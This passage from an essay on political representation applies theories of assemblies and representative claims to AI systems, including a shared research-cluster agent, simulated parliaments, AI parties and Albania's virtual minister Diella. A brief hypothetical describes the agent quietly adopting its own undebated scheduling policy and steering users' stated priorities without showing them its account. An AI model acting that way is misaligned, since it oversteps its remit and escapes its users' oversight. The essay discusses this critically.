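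Sieyès had a further idea, which he called exchange, but he left it unfinished. Mor develops it into the claim that politics needs its own stage, with a fixed place and formal rules, where opponents can fight out a question and then go home.

### What distinguishes law

Most official decisions have an author who can explain them. A soldier who doesn't understand an order can ask the officer, and an ambassador can telephone the ministry before voting. Mor calls this referability and argues that law lacks it. The members of a parliamentary majority may have voted for the same text for different reasons, so nobody can say with authority what "the author" meant, and only the text counts.

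Four properties set law apart from other political decisions:

| Property | What it requires | A decision without it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | It covers unknown future cases, whoever they involve | A judge's sentence on one offender |
| Sources | People can recognise it as law from its origin and the procedure behind it | A minister's promise in an interview |
| Publicity | The people it binds can know what it says | A secret order for a drone attack |
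| Norm-applying institutions | Separate bodies, such as courts, apply it to particular cases | A general's order, which the general can explain or change |

Mor then asks how many people could make a decision with all four properties. Mor argues that the whole people could not, even though modern communications have removed the practical objection to direct democracy. The philosopher Peter Singer was already imagining voting machines in every home in 1974. If the whole people adopted a general rule on Monday, they could settle an awkward case on Tuesday however they liked. No court could hold them to the rule, because no other body has authority over the whole people. Their decisions would be democratic, but they would lack generality and independent institutions to apply them.

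A single lawgiver or a small committee has a version of the same problem. Its members can say what they meant, and their answer carries weight, so the rule becomes whatever they say it is in each new case. An assistant that wrote the cluster's scheduling policy, applied it every night and explained it would be a lawgiver of this kind. If Viktor asked it at midnight whether "urgent" covered his job, its answer would effectively be a new policy.

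That leaves a body of roughly 100 to 1,000 people, too large for informal consensus but small enough to debate in one place. The body also needs a meeting place, procedures, and a formal connection to the people's expressed preferences, such as an election. Mor mentions a rule of thumb that a legislature should have about as many members as the cube root of the population, which gives 400 for a country of 64 million and about 1.6 for the four researchers.

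We think this argument shows less than Mor claims. Swiss and Californian voters pass general laws in referendums, and courts apply them to cases that no voter had considered. Parliaments can change a law to suit a single case, and the British Parliament cannot bind its successors. To protect a general rule from its makers, a country needs a further rule that keeps them out of particular cases, and it can impose that further rule on bodies of many sizes. It could even let one minister write regulations and forbid the courts to ask what the minister intended.

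Whether legislatures should make only general norms is also in doubt. In *Representative Legislatures, Grammars of Political Representation and the Generality of Statutes*, Tsarapatsanis separates the requirement that each statute be general from the broader idea that law should be general, and argues that the answer depends on a country's shared understanding of what legislatures are for. The paper contrasts a French understanding that goes back to Sieyès with an American one that goes back to Madison.

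The remaining part of Mor's argument is a strong practical reason to prefer assemblies. Privately pressuring several hundred rival members is much harder than pressuring one author, and no single member owns a text they have all fought over. A lone lawgiver would have to choose to keep making rules separate from applying them every time someone asked for a favour, whereas an assembly can hardly avoid keeping them separate.

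### Voice and vote

People want at least two things from a representative system, which Mor calls voice and vote. A person has a voice when others must hear them before the decision, even if hearing them doesn't change the outcome. They have a vote when their preference affects the outcome.

A group that gains voice can lose some of its vote. In the 1990s, several southern American states redrew their electoral districts so that some had large Black majorities. These districts elected more Black members of Congress, who raised issues that white members had neglected. But the neighbouring districts lost many of the Black voters who had helped to elect white Democrats, and Republicans won a lot of those seats. After the 1994 election, the new Black members were all in the minority party. Mor observes that we cannot use existing theories of representation to judge whether Black voters' gain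 in voice was worth the partial loss of their vote.

The constitution that Sieyès proposed in 1799 largely separated debating laws from voting on them. A Tribunate of 120 members could debate legislation, and a Legislative Assembly of 400 could vote on it but not deliberate. Napoleon altered the plan to strengthen the executive, and by 1802 he had replaced it.

AI systems can separate voice from vote even more completely. A shared agent could interview every resident of a city for an hour, giving them more voice than a parliament does, and then ignore what they said. It could also infer Rosa's preferences from her past jobs and give them full weight without asking her anything, so that she had a vote but no voice. The weighted sum that Yang and colleagues proposed for an assistant with many users includes each person's vote but has no term for voice, and adjusting the weights cannot correct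 that.

Having a voice matters most to people who expect to lose. Mor worries about groups that no plausible majority will ever include, because they may decide to wreck a system that never does anything for them. A hearing might keep them in the system for a while, but being heard for thirty years without ever affecting a decision seems unlikely to satisfy anybody.

### Waldron, Arendt and Young

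Three other thinkers defend plural bodies for reasons that do not depend on Mor's definition of law.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron begins with what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he points out that cabinets usually have one or two dozen members and high courts between five and a dozen, while legislatures have hundreds, a comparison Mor also reports. A wish for wider participation can't explain the difference, since even a large legislature leaves out almost everyone. Waldron thinks law should come from a process that makes a society's disagreements visible. Majority voting respects the participants by counting their opinions equally, and no one has to pretend that the losers were confused.

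Waldron asks why existing legislatures have taken this form, while Mor tries to show from the concept of law that only such a body could make law. Waldron's argument is less ambitious and, in our view, safer, because Swiss referendums are not a counterexample to it. It also counts against an AI legislator, even one whose laws were excellent, because the system would process citizens' views about justice as information without giving those views a share in the decision.

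Hannah Arendt wrote in *The Human Condition* (1958) that "men, not Man, live on the earth", and she took this plurality to be the condition of all political life. Each of us sees the common world from a different position, and when we act among equals we start things that none of us controls. Arendt thought philosophers since Plato had tried to escape this uncertainty by making politics resemble a craft, in which one person has the plan and others carry it out. By her standard, an administrator who gave all citizens exactly what they wanted would still have abolished politics.

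Arendt is an awkward ally for Mor. Mor builds the whole case on popular sovereignty, which Arendt distrusted because she thought it was another way of imagining that a people has a single will. In *On Revolution* (1963), she argued that representatives can stand for people's interests but not for their opinions, because people form opinions only by discussing things with others. She admired small councils that any citizen could join. If she was right, voters who leave the debating to parliament miss the chance to form opinions, and they would miss it equally if they left the debating to a machine.

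For Iris Marion Young, the difficulty is that nobody can occupy every social position. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she describes a social perspective as affecting where people start reasoning, but not necessarily what they conclude. Her example was the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American newspaper whose writers ranged from libertarians to socialists but shared a sense of which events mattered and why. A bus driver and a passenger in a wheelchair may both support public transport and still notice different things about the same bus. Young thought a small committee could often represent a perspective better than one individual, because its members would differ.

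Young's argument applies to advisory boards and local commissions as much as to legislatures. It is also more demanding than Mor's in one respect, since an elected assembly of three hundred prosperous lawyers could meet all of Mor's conditions and still never ask how people in wheelchairs board a bus. But Young did not think a single representative was always illegitimate. She thought representatives inevitably differ from the people they represent and should therefore keep consulting them.

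### A plural body inside one system

A defender of the shared agent can accept much of this and reply that a single system may contain many voices. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish and colleagues, 2023) presents the most precise version of this idea that researchers have built. It produces a slate, a short list of statements that together represent a population's opinions, much as a small parliament might.

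A language model predicts how much each participant would agree with a given statement, and it writes new statements to suit a chosen group. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The procedure looks for a statement that a group of 20 would all rate as highly as possible, assigns it to them, removes them, and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

The result should satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. Let *n* be the number of people, *k* the number of statements, and *u*ᵢ(*a*) the value that person *i* gives to statement *a*. Each person is assigned to one statement on the slate, *s*ᵢ, with about *n*/*k* people for each statement. The condition rules out any group of at least *n*/*k* people for whom there is another statement *a* and a level *t* such that, for every member of the group,

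*u*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *t* and *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) < *t*

If 20 of the 100 agree on something, the slate can't leave all 20 with statements they like less.

The "balanced" condition requires the slate to reflect how many people hold each view. Suppose 80 residents want a street closed to cars, 20 want it open, and the slate has five statements. Plain justified representation, a weaker condition, would permit one statement for closure and four against, because everyone could find at least one statement to agree with. The balanced version has to assign 20 people to each statement, so 60 supporters of closure would be assigned statements they reject and could demand better. The slate therefore needs four statements for closure and one against. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) extends this to statements of different lengths. It limits the total length of the slate and requires each opinion's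 share of the space to reflect how common it is.

In the pilot, Fish and colleagues collected free-text opinions from 100 people on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and reduced these opinions to a slate of five statements. 93 of 100 participants said the slate represented them "mostly" or "perfectly".

The slate still has a threshold, so a group of 19 isn't guaranteed a statement. The slate also leaves the decision to somebody else. The five statements are fixed text and can't deliberate, so together they resemble the portrait that Parker thought a parliament should be.

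*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for deciding which online comments are toxic, a question on which people disagree sharply. The system learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would judge a new comment, rather than only what the majority would say. The operator then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example by requiring half of its twelve members to be women or to belong to a group that the comments often attack. The system picks matching individuals, predicts their judgments and combines them into a verdict. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The method makes an important choice visible, because the operator has to state whose judgment counts. But the jurors do not make that choice, and they never learn that the system has predicted their judgments.

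The moral parliament adds bargaining. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed this idea for a person unsure which moral theory is true. Someone who is 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 40 per cent confident in a theory of rights imagines a parliament with 60 delegates for the first and 40 for the second. Under simple majority rule the 40 would never win, so the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The larger party then has a reason to make concessions on questions that matter more to the smaller one. In an earlier version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the delegates believe in the lottery, but the option with the most votes always wins. This deception does no harm when all 100 delegates are parts of one person's reasoning, because that person answers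 for the result. If the delegates stood for 100 different people, each of those people could reasonably complain about being misled.

### Whether simulated members can object, vote and lose

Simulated members can produce objections. Before the real Viktor has read a new policy, a simulated Viktor might point out that it discriminates against long jobs. Arendt would probably have approved, since she thought that good judgment involves imagining how a question looks to people who are absent. But she regarded this imagining as preparation for judging, and the absent people kept their own opinions. The simulated Viktor can raise only objections the model predicts Viktor would have. If the operator ignores an objection, the simulation can't walk out, tell a newspaper or recruit Omar. The objection has standing only if the real Viktor can see it, correct it and insist on an answer.

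The case for simulated votes is weaker. Even if an exit poll predicted an election perfectly, we would not let the pollster appoint the government. A vote gives the voter some power, including the power to defy predictions, whereas a prediction of that vote leaves the power with whoever makes and uses it. Adding more simulated members doesn't help much. A parliament of 500 is hard to control because its members have their own careers, friends and grudges, but an operator who dislikes what 500 simulated members have decided can quickly edit the instructions and run the debate again.

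In a real assembly, the losing side stays in the assembly and can raise the question again the next year. Simulated members cannot lose in this sense. If the simulated Rosa is outvoted, the real Rosa's job doesn't run, and she may never know there was a vote. Lazar and Manuali's objection about losers applies to her even more strongly than to someone who loses to a consensus statement.

Ordinary voters are also absent from parliament, and lose votes there through people they have never met, so standing does not require everyone's presence. But voters have an elected member who must seek their votes again, and they can watch that member lose. A system could come closer to this if real people chose the simulated members, could take over from them at any point, and cast the binding votes themselves. The simulated body would then resemble a very large advisory staff for a human assembly, and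 its members would get their standing from the people they spoke for. Experiments with agents that deliberate for real people have begun to test parts of this arrangement.

### Which decisions need an assembly

The argument for assemblies is strongest where a state makes general rules that bind everyone. In that case, a single AI system that simulated a parliament would be a poor substitute for a real one, even if it predicted every member's vote correctly.

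Mor gives the assembly one other task, supervising the government. A legislature that let an AI system run a tax office would therefore have to keep questioning the system, reading its records and changing its instructions. The assembly would not have to do the office's work itself, because Mor holds that clerks, judges, generals and ministers rightly decide particular cases alone or in small groups. Mor also counts it as an advantage that others can ask these officials what they meant.

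Mor's argument applies only to states, so it doesn't cover the cluster, and four colleagues who can talk over lunch don't need a parliament. Dividing tonight's tokens is administration, and a shared agent may do it under rules the researchers have made. The danger is that the agent will make its own rules without anyone noticing. If it has let short jobs go first for three months because that was easiest, the group has a general policy that nobody debated. The researchers could ask it to list such habits once a month and vote on which to keep.

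Advice doesn't bind anyone, so it doesn't require an assembly. Young's argument still has some force here, since an adviser who overlooks the needs of wheelchair users has already narrowed the options. A slate of statements or a simulated jury suits advisory work well because it can present a minister with five incompatible views. If it badly misstates one of them, the people who hold that view can say so before the minister decides.

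## Claims: representatives help to make the groups they speak for

Most theories of representation start with existing groups and address who may act for them. Constructivists, who study representative claims, hold that people who offer to speak for a group help to create it by telling its members who they are and what they want. For example, a minister can ask what wheelchair users think of a bus route only after somebody has described them as a group with a shared concern.

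In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, Fossen traces the idea back to Hobbes, who thought that a people exists only through its sovereign. In his view, a shared sovereign is enough to make a multitude one people, even if its members go on disagreeing. Recent constructivists add that representatives help to shape what the members think and want.

### The parts of a claim

The political theorist Michael Saward gives the standard version of the view in *The Representative Claim* (2006). He objects that Pitkin looked closely at representatives but treated the people they represent as already known. A member of parliament could describe the same district as a commuter town, a community of families or a declining port. Each description is partial and suggests a different kind of person to speak for the place. Candidates therefore choose their constituents, in a sense, by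 portraying them so that the candidate looks like the obvious spokesperson.

Saward divides a representative claim into five parts. Here they are for the sentence "this system speaks for its users", said about the cluster's shared agent:

| Part | Meaning | On the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whoever makes the claim | The developer, the institute or the assistant itself |
| Subject | What the maker puts forward as the representative | The assistant |
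| Object | The group as the claim portrays it | "Users" who all want an efficient service |
| Referent | The actual people | Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa |
| Audience | The people whom the maker asks to accept the claim | The researchers, the institute's director or a supplier |

The sentence means different things depending on who says it and to whom. If the developer's sales team says it to the director, the director may pay for the system before any of the researchers has heard of it. If the assistant says it to a supplier, the supplier may treat the assistant's orders as the group's. The word "users" also makes four people who compete for the same tokens sound like customers with a common interest, and it leaves out people the system affects but doesn't serve.

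Saward compares the object to a self-portrait by Rembrandt, which is not Rembrandt. *Making representations*, a critical response, argues that the referent is unnecessary, because people can reach the actual group only through some interpretation of it, and rival interpretations are enough to explain political argument. That may be right as metaphysics, but the referent is worth keeping for AI systems, because a developer can easily mistake the stored profile of Viktor for Viktor himself, who can complain when the profile can't.

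Makers have to build their claims from familiar ideas, such as "I am one of you", and audiences may still reject them. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, and much of the public did not accept this portrayal. Saward calls this response "reading back" and sums it up in the question "who are you to tell me what I want?"

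A claim to speak for people can also silence them, because others may then see no need to hear from them directly. But the claim also gives them a shared name under which they can object. If the assistant blames the delays on "heavy users" in its monthly report, Viktor and Omar may realize that the label describes them both and start complaining together.

Saward suggests that people make new or controversial claims openly and leave familiar ones implicit. An AI candidate for parliament has to announce whom it represents. A shop that uses a language model to summarise "what our customers say" makes the same kind of claim implicitly, and hardly anyone thinks to dispute it.

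### How representation forms preferences

Lisa Disch, another political theorist, takes the argument further in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011). Researchers expect representatives to respond to citizens' preferences, but they also find that those preferences depend on context, such as the wording of a question. Disch thinks the fault lies with the expectation rather than with the citizens. On Disch's account, representatives mobilise people around a description of their interests, and so help to form the preferences they report.

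Suppose the cluster's assistant asks each of the four researchers every evening to rate the urgency of that night's jobs from one to ten. Within a few weeks, they will probably think of their work in terms of urgency and argue over whose scores are too high. If the assistant had asked what science would lose by waiting, they might have formed different views about the same jobs. Their scores are sincere, and an aggregation rule could combine them perfectly, but the assistant helped to produce those scores by choosing the question.

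The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fossen's distinction between acting for somebody, as a politician acts for voters, and portraying something in a certain way, as a picture does. The four researchers and their unfinished jobs exist before anyone acts for them, but they become "a group that cares most about urgency" only when somebody portrays them that way. A representative can therefore respond to real people and still influence how they see themselves.

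Rehfeld argues that someone becomes a representative when the relevant audience accepts them as one. A dictatorship's ambassador represents the country at the United Nations because other governments recognise the ambassador, even if no citizen had a say. This account describes how representation happens and treats whether it is justified as a separate question. If a supplier accepts the assistant's orders as the group's, the assistant represents the group to that supplier, whatever Viktor thinks.

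Wolkenstein and Wratil (2025), in *Political Representation as Communicative Practice*, choose a different audience and define representation as a relationship that arises when citizens approve of what politicians communicate to them in their official roles. By this definition, someone who votes for a party out of habit, expecting nothing from it, has no representative. An unelected ruler may represent the people who approve of him, though not democratically. If a city council treated a chatbot as the voice of residents who had never heard of it, the chatbot would represent them in Rehfeld's sense but not in Wolkenstein and Wratil's.

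### Representatives whom nobody elected

The musician Bono said that he represents many people in Africa, and added, "They haven't asked me to represent them." Montanaro (2008), in *Self-Authorized Representatives*, asks when a claim like this can be democratic. Elections usually tie representation to territory, but problems such as climate change cross borders. A self-appointed representative can speak for the people a decision affects, wherever they live.

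Montanaro sets two conditions. The representative must respond to the needs of people whom existing institutions neglect, and must give those people some real influence over what the representative says and does. Someone who meets only the first condition is a trustee, who may achieve a lot but treats the represented as people to look after. Someone who gives influence only to people who are already powerful acts as another lobby for them. Montanaro's example of a representative who meets neither condition is Osama bin Laden, who claimed to speak for the followers of Islam without consulting them.

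Authorisation can come after the claim, from members who join, donors who pay, or peers and newspapers that endorse it. Supporters can then hold the representative to account by leaving, complaining or damaging its reputation. But Montanaro notes that poor and marginalised people are unlikely to pay membership fees and generally can't leave the situation that made them need a representative. They depend heavily on the representative listening to them.

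A free chatbot that explains tenants' rights and lobbies the city on their behalf could be a good trustee. A million downloads would not make it more than a trustee, since people may have downloaded it only for the advice. The chatbot would meet Montanaro's second condition only if its developer let tenants help decide what it lobbies for.

In *Democracy within, justice without* (2021), the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that audiences make people representatives, so people cannot appoint themselves. In 1895 the Black educator Booker T. Washington told an audience in Atlanta that the wisest Black Americans thought it foolish to agitate for social equality. The audience took him to be speaking for Black Americans, and two presidents later sought his advice on race relations. Even W. E. B. Du Bois, who thought Washington had conceded far too much, acknowledged him as Black Americans' one recognised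 spokesman.

An audience can also conscript a representative who does not know about the role or does not want it. In later work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salkin lists several ways this can happen. The audience may attribute a person's statements to the group, treat that person as a credible source on what its members want, rely on what the person says about the group, or invite the person to stand in for it. These criteria also fit chatbots well. A journalist who asks a language model what farmers think of a new tax, and prints the answer, has treated the model as a credible source on farmers. A disclaimer from the developer would not undo this, because the role depends on how the audience behaves.

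Salkin argues that informal representatives of oppressed and marginalised groups owe those groups two sets of duties. The first, "democracy within", concerns how representatives treat the group. They should consult its members, welcome criticism, be open about their actions, and train possible replacements so that the group does not depend on its current representatives. The second, "justice without", concerns what representatives say on the group's behalf and to whom.

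These duties can conflict. Suppose that during the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, the city had offered Martin Luther King a good deal in a closed meeting, and the deal would have collapsed if he had left to consult the riders. Salkin thinks a representative should normally consult first, because people already at the mercy of many others should not also be at the mercy of their own spokesman. The duty to consult is weaker if the group has already shown that it accepts the representative, if it has other spokespeople, or if waiting would expose people to violence.

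An AI system could do much of the first set. It could consult far more people than King could, take complaints at any hour, and publish every message it sent to the city. Salkin thinks safe ways to complain matter especially for people who have reason to hide, such as undocumented migrants, because their representative may be unable to find them. A chatbot could give them a safe way to complain, but it could also do them great harm if the police obtained its records.

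Other duties require people to act. Complaints achieve little unless someone who controls the system changes it in response. Training replacements goes against the interests of a company that wants its product to be indispensable, so the company or its customers would have to decide to do it anyway.

Deciding which audiences to address can also require a person. Salkin imagines a male supremacist association inviting a representative of women to give a speech that would persuade it to stop defending rape. The representative may still have decisive reason to decline, because accepting could show the association respect it does not deserve. A developer could programme a system to decline such invitations, but the refusal would express something mainly because people endorsed it.

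### AI parties and candidates

In May 2022 the artists' collective Computer Lars and the non-profit MindFuture Foundation founded the Synthetic Party in Denmark. Its figurehead was a chatbot called Leader Lars, built from the writings of fringe parties since 1970. VICE's *This Danish Political Party Is Led by an AI* reports that the chatbot was meant to represent the values of Danes who do not vote, and that the party's human members would carry out its programme.

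Descriptions of the party give different figures for the share of non-voters. The Local's *Could next party in Danish parliament be led by AI?* (2022) puts it at around 15 per cent, while VICE and the museum Ujazdowski Castle's page *Leader Lars of the Synthetic Party* put it at 20 per cent. The party's picture of these people was even more doubtful. It believed that they had stayed at home because no traditional party appealed to them, and it used the texts of more than 200 tiny parties to work out what they wanted instead. But some non-voters are ill, busy or fairly content, and people who found parties and write programmes are very different from non-voters. A project description from Aarhus University states that non-voters by definition have no party on the ballot, which assumes what the party needed to show.

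The party also tried to sound like the people it described, which in Saward's terms was a version of the claim "I am one of you". According to Aarhus University's *Article on Asker Bryld Staunæs' project and the importance of language*, Staunæs, a member of the collective, wanted to simulate the messy, informal tone of many political discussions.

A party that speaks for non-voters can easily mistake their silence for agreement. Under Danish election law, silence counted against a new party, because it needed about 20,000 signatures to stand. The Synthetic Party had about a dozen shortly before the election of November 2022, and it did not get on the ballot. Journalists and the art world were most receptive to it. It was more successful as art, because it made people ask who does speak for non-voters.

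In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as AI Steve. Residents could talk to a chatbot version of him at any hour and suggest policies. Local volunteers, called validators, would score the proposals, and Endacott promised to follow the majority's view in Parliament. He won 179 votes, about 0.3 per cent, and came last.

This claim was easier to contest than the Danish one. Its audience was the voters of one district, who could argue with the policies before the election and reject Endacott on the day. If he had won, they would have had a human MP whom they could vote out at the next election. The claim was weakest in its reliance on validators, whose scores Endacott would have presented as the wishes of Brighton, although people who volunteer to rate policies may differ a great deal from their neighbours.

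Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions, and lost heavily in the primary. OpenAI had already shut down an early version of VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning, so the supplier, as well as the voters, could reject VIC as a representative. In September 2025 the Japanese party Path to Rebirth announced that an AI system would lead it after its founder resigned. The party had won no seats that summer, so few people outside it had any reason to accept or reject the new leader. Albania's government also appointed a virtual minister that September, and voters had no ballot on which to reject it.

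Staunæs has since moved from a party to an institution. *Synthetic Chamber*, written with Malý, proposes a constitutional body in which several AI agents deliberate and produce differing opinions, with records others can audit. Legislatures could respond to these opinions in public. The chamber would also speak for future generations and for parts of nature. Its purpose would be to keep disagreement going rather than to reach consensus.

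The proposal improves on Leader Lars by offering several portraits of the public instead of one and by having a definite audience, whose members voters can remove. But the disagreement it describes is among the agents, and a legislature that dislikes an opinion could ignore it. Citizens would need a way to object to an agent's account of them, and legislators would need a duty to answer. Rivers and unborn people cannot object, so human guardians would have to object for them.

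### Technologies that shape the publics they describe

Constructivism applies to the tools of representation as well as to candidates. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell complains that people in AI usually imagine democracy as a representative sample of citizens deliberating politely. Such a sample provides information about what the public might think, but the public has not authorised it. The sample doesn't report back, and it has often dissolved before anyone else learns its conclusions. Whoever convened it can ignore inconvenient conclusions.

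Farrell and Hahrie Han think of a public as a lasting relationship among people who face a shared problem and organise to solve it. The members form their views partly by seeing what other members think, through a technology or institution such as a coffee house, a newspaper, an election or an opinion poll. A new way of depicting the public therefore changes the public. If a campaign uses AI to send every voter a different message, it may win their votes but leave them with no common cause, so the coalition could break up at the first disagreement.

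Their example of a stronger public is ISAIAH, an organising group in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, child-care providers and rural residents. When the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the group were furious, while the Muslim coalition and some rural members supported the ruling. The group stayed together after difficult discussions, which its leaders could manage because they had spent years negotiating their differences in regular meetings. The next year it helped to win a large package of social legislation. Even an accurate AI summary of members' opinions on abortion that summer could have helped to break up the group by showing members only what divided them.

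Farrell and Han do not think AI must weaken publics. A tool like the Habermas Machine might help an organised group find a common purpose, and they regard its effects as a question for research. Even on the cluster, how the researchers are described could matter. A nightly ranking of jobs presents them as four competitors, while a note that Nadia's results depend on Rosa's data could be just as true and would present them as colleagues.

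### Contestation as a test

If representatives help to create the preferences they report, constructivists need a way to tell representation from manipulation. A dictator with effective enough propaganda could make people content with his rule and then represent their preferences faithfully. New Books Network's summary of Disch's *Making Constituencies* (2021) raises this worry, along with doubts about whether citizens can judge their own interests.

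Saward, in *Making Representations*, argues that a claim to represent a group gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Much depends on which constituency that is, and Wilker, in *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation*, points out that Saward's audience may be the group itself, the whole electorate or the officials who decide whom to listen to. The group's own judgment should normally count most toward legitimacy. Otherwise the institute's director could make the assistant a legitimate representative of the researchers just by believing the sales team's claim that it speaks for them.

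Acceptance isn't enough either, because manipulators can produce it. Disch proposes judging representation by its reflexivity, roughly how far the whole system brings out objections from the represented and takes account of them. On this view, changing what people want is not wrong in itself. A union organiser who persuades forty cleaners that they are underpaid has changed their preferences, but any of them can argue back, listen to the employer, or stand for the organiser's job.

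Suppose the cluster's assistant concludes that the researchers care most about urgency, asks only questions that confirm this, and never shows them the conclusion. The researchers can't dispute a description they have never seen, even though nobody has lied to them. To pass the test, the assistant would have to show them its account of their priorities and allow their objections to change the next allocation.

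The test is hardest to apply when a system is so persuasive that nobody objects. Salkin warns that oppressed people may be silent because of their oppression rather than because they support their representative. Whether anyone has both the means and a motive to point out errors is better evidence than silence. Politicians have professional opponents who do this. An assistant that also writes a group's minutes, answers its questions and summarises its news has no such opponents, so the researchers would be wise to get a second account of their priorities that is independent of the assistant, even if they have to write it themselves.

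A claim that survives criticism still doesn't give its maker the right to commit anyone. Salkin allows that a group's acceptance may, in rare cases, let an informal representative make binding commitments for it. But Salkin's clearest example of acceptance is the Montgomery bus boycott, where the organisers hoped that 60 per cent of Black riders would stay off the buses and nearly all Black riders did. Having many satisfied users is much weaker evidence that a group has accepted an AI system as its representative.

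## Who authorises the system, and who answers for it

Somebody has to give a representative the right to commit a group, and somebody has to answer for how the representative uses that right. Albania's Constitutional Court had to consider both questions in 2026 because the government had given an AI system the title of minister.

### Albania's virtual minister

On 12 September 2025 Albania's President Bajram Begaj signed a decree appointing Edi Rama prime minister, and on 15 September he signed another appointing the cabinet. The decrees also made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, a virtual minister of artificial intelligence. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* describes Diella's task as overseeing public procurement, the process by which the state buys from private firms. The government hoped to reduce corruption by giving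 this task to a program, which cannot benefit from a bribe.

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry, given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any law, and bypassed the rules for appointing ministers.

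On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority. It reasoned from the rule of law that, as a general principle, using AI cannot change who holds public powers or who answers for them, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) prints the court's statement in full.

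The court then looked for a ground for reviewing the decrees and found none. It may review general rules, but these passages concerned one person, the prime minister. It may settle disputes between branches of the state over their powers, but the 39 members were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one. It may also check whether a minister was eligible and properly appointed, but it found that Diella held no office, whatever the decrees had called it.

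The court published its full reasons on 9 November, and Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the main parts. According to the court, Diella is a program without a body. It has no legal capacity, so it cannot hold rights or act independently in law, and the rules about who may become a minister do not apply to it. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or liability of its own. The court considered it an instrument for processing data in tenders. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the contested passages as unconstitutional.

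The challenge therefore failed partly because, in law, Albania had not appointed anybody. This is reassuring in one way, since Diella holds no power and Rama cannot blame it for a bad decision. In Hobbes's terms, Rama is the actor, and Diella is closer to the mask. Rama used much the same idea when Diella addressed parliament. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, he gave Diella his own speaking time because the decree had made it one of his responsibilities. The avatar then said it had been hurt by people calling it unconstitutional.

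The ruling is less reassuring about the future. The rules on eligibility, conflicting posts and appointment protect the public from people who hold power, but they apply only to office-holders, so a government could avoid them by giving a minister's work to a program and having an official sign the results. Suppose Diella ranked twenty bids for a road, and an official with ten minutes to spare approved the top one. Legally, the decision would be the official's, even though Diella had largely made it. The court's principle forbids replacing public power with a tool in this way, but someone would have to bring a case about a real tender to enforce it. A firm that lost the contract would be better placed to do so than 39 politicians, since it could point to a decision that harmed it.

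### What Diella has done so far

No such case seems close. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, August 2026) still described monitoring purchases and evaluating tenders as tasks Rama expected it to help with "eventually".

The government presented a new system of centralised procurement on 17 November 2026. Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, reported the event as a presentation by "Minister Diella". But Rama's speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, described most of Diella's work as still to come. Rama announced that the government was ready to start building the electronic system. Diella would collect each firm's documents from more than 40 public registers, and would supervise the writing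 of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. According to the agency's summary, people would continue to make the decisions.

Rama also reported that procedures without competition had fallen from 31 per cent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 per cent the previous year. Diella can have contributed little to this fall, because it received its title only in September of that year. So far it has mainly been a symbol in Pitkin's sense. In *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, Jakes calls it the face of Rama's campaign against corruption and notes that it has spoken at international conferences.

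The National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella, is under investigation. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The accusations concern the agency's own contracts rather than anything Diella did, but they show why a machine that can't take bribes offers limited protection against corruption. An official who can no longer sell a decision may still be able to sell a change in the scoring criteria, which would affect every later tender and might be harder to notice.

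### Decisions a society must authorise itself

The Albanian court applied existing law, so its decision doesn't settle whether a country should change its constitution to give a system like Diella a real office.

Slater responds to the case for decision-making by advanced AI by arguing that a society must authorise certain decisions itself. Going to war is a plausible example. The citizens will have to fight the war and pay for it, and they will share responsibility for the people their army kills. They therefore have a claim to make the decision, even if they would make it less well than an AI system, which might correctly predict that the war would save lives.

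Much depends on what it means for a society to approve a war itself. Citizens rarely approve a war individually, because a parliament or president does it for them. If a president's approval counts as the society's own because the citizens elected the president, the approval of a machine they had elected might count too. To rule out the machine, one must also claim that a society acts for itself only when some of its own members decide. This claim is convincing for war, where those who decide should have to live in the country afterwards, but much less so for the timing of traffic lights.

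Ted Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* (2024) argues that different proposals for AI in politics rest on different assumptions about why democracy is worth having. Someone who values democracy only for the laws it produces should welcome an automated politician that takes no bribes, never tires and knows what every voter wants, if it makes better laws. Someone who also values citizens governing themselves as equals will think it leaves out much of what democracy is for, because citizens would receive good government without taking part in it.

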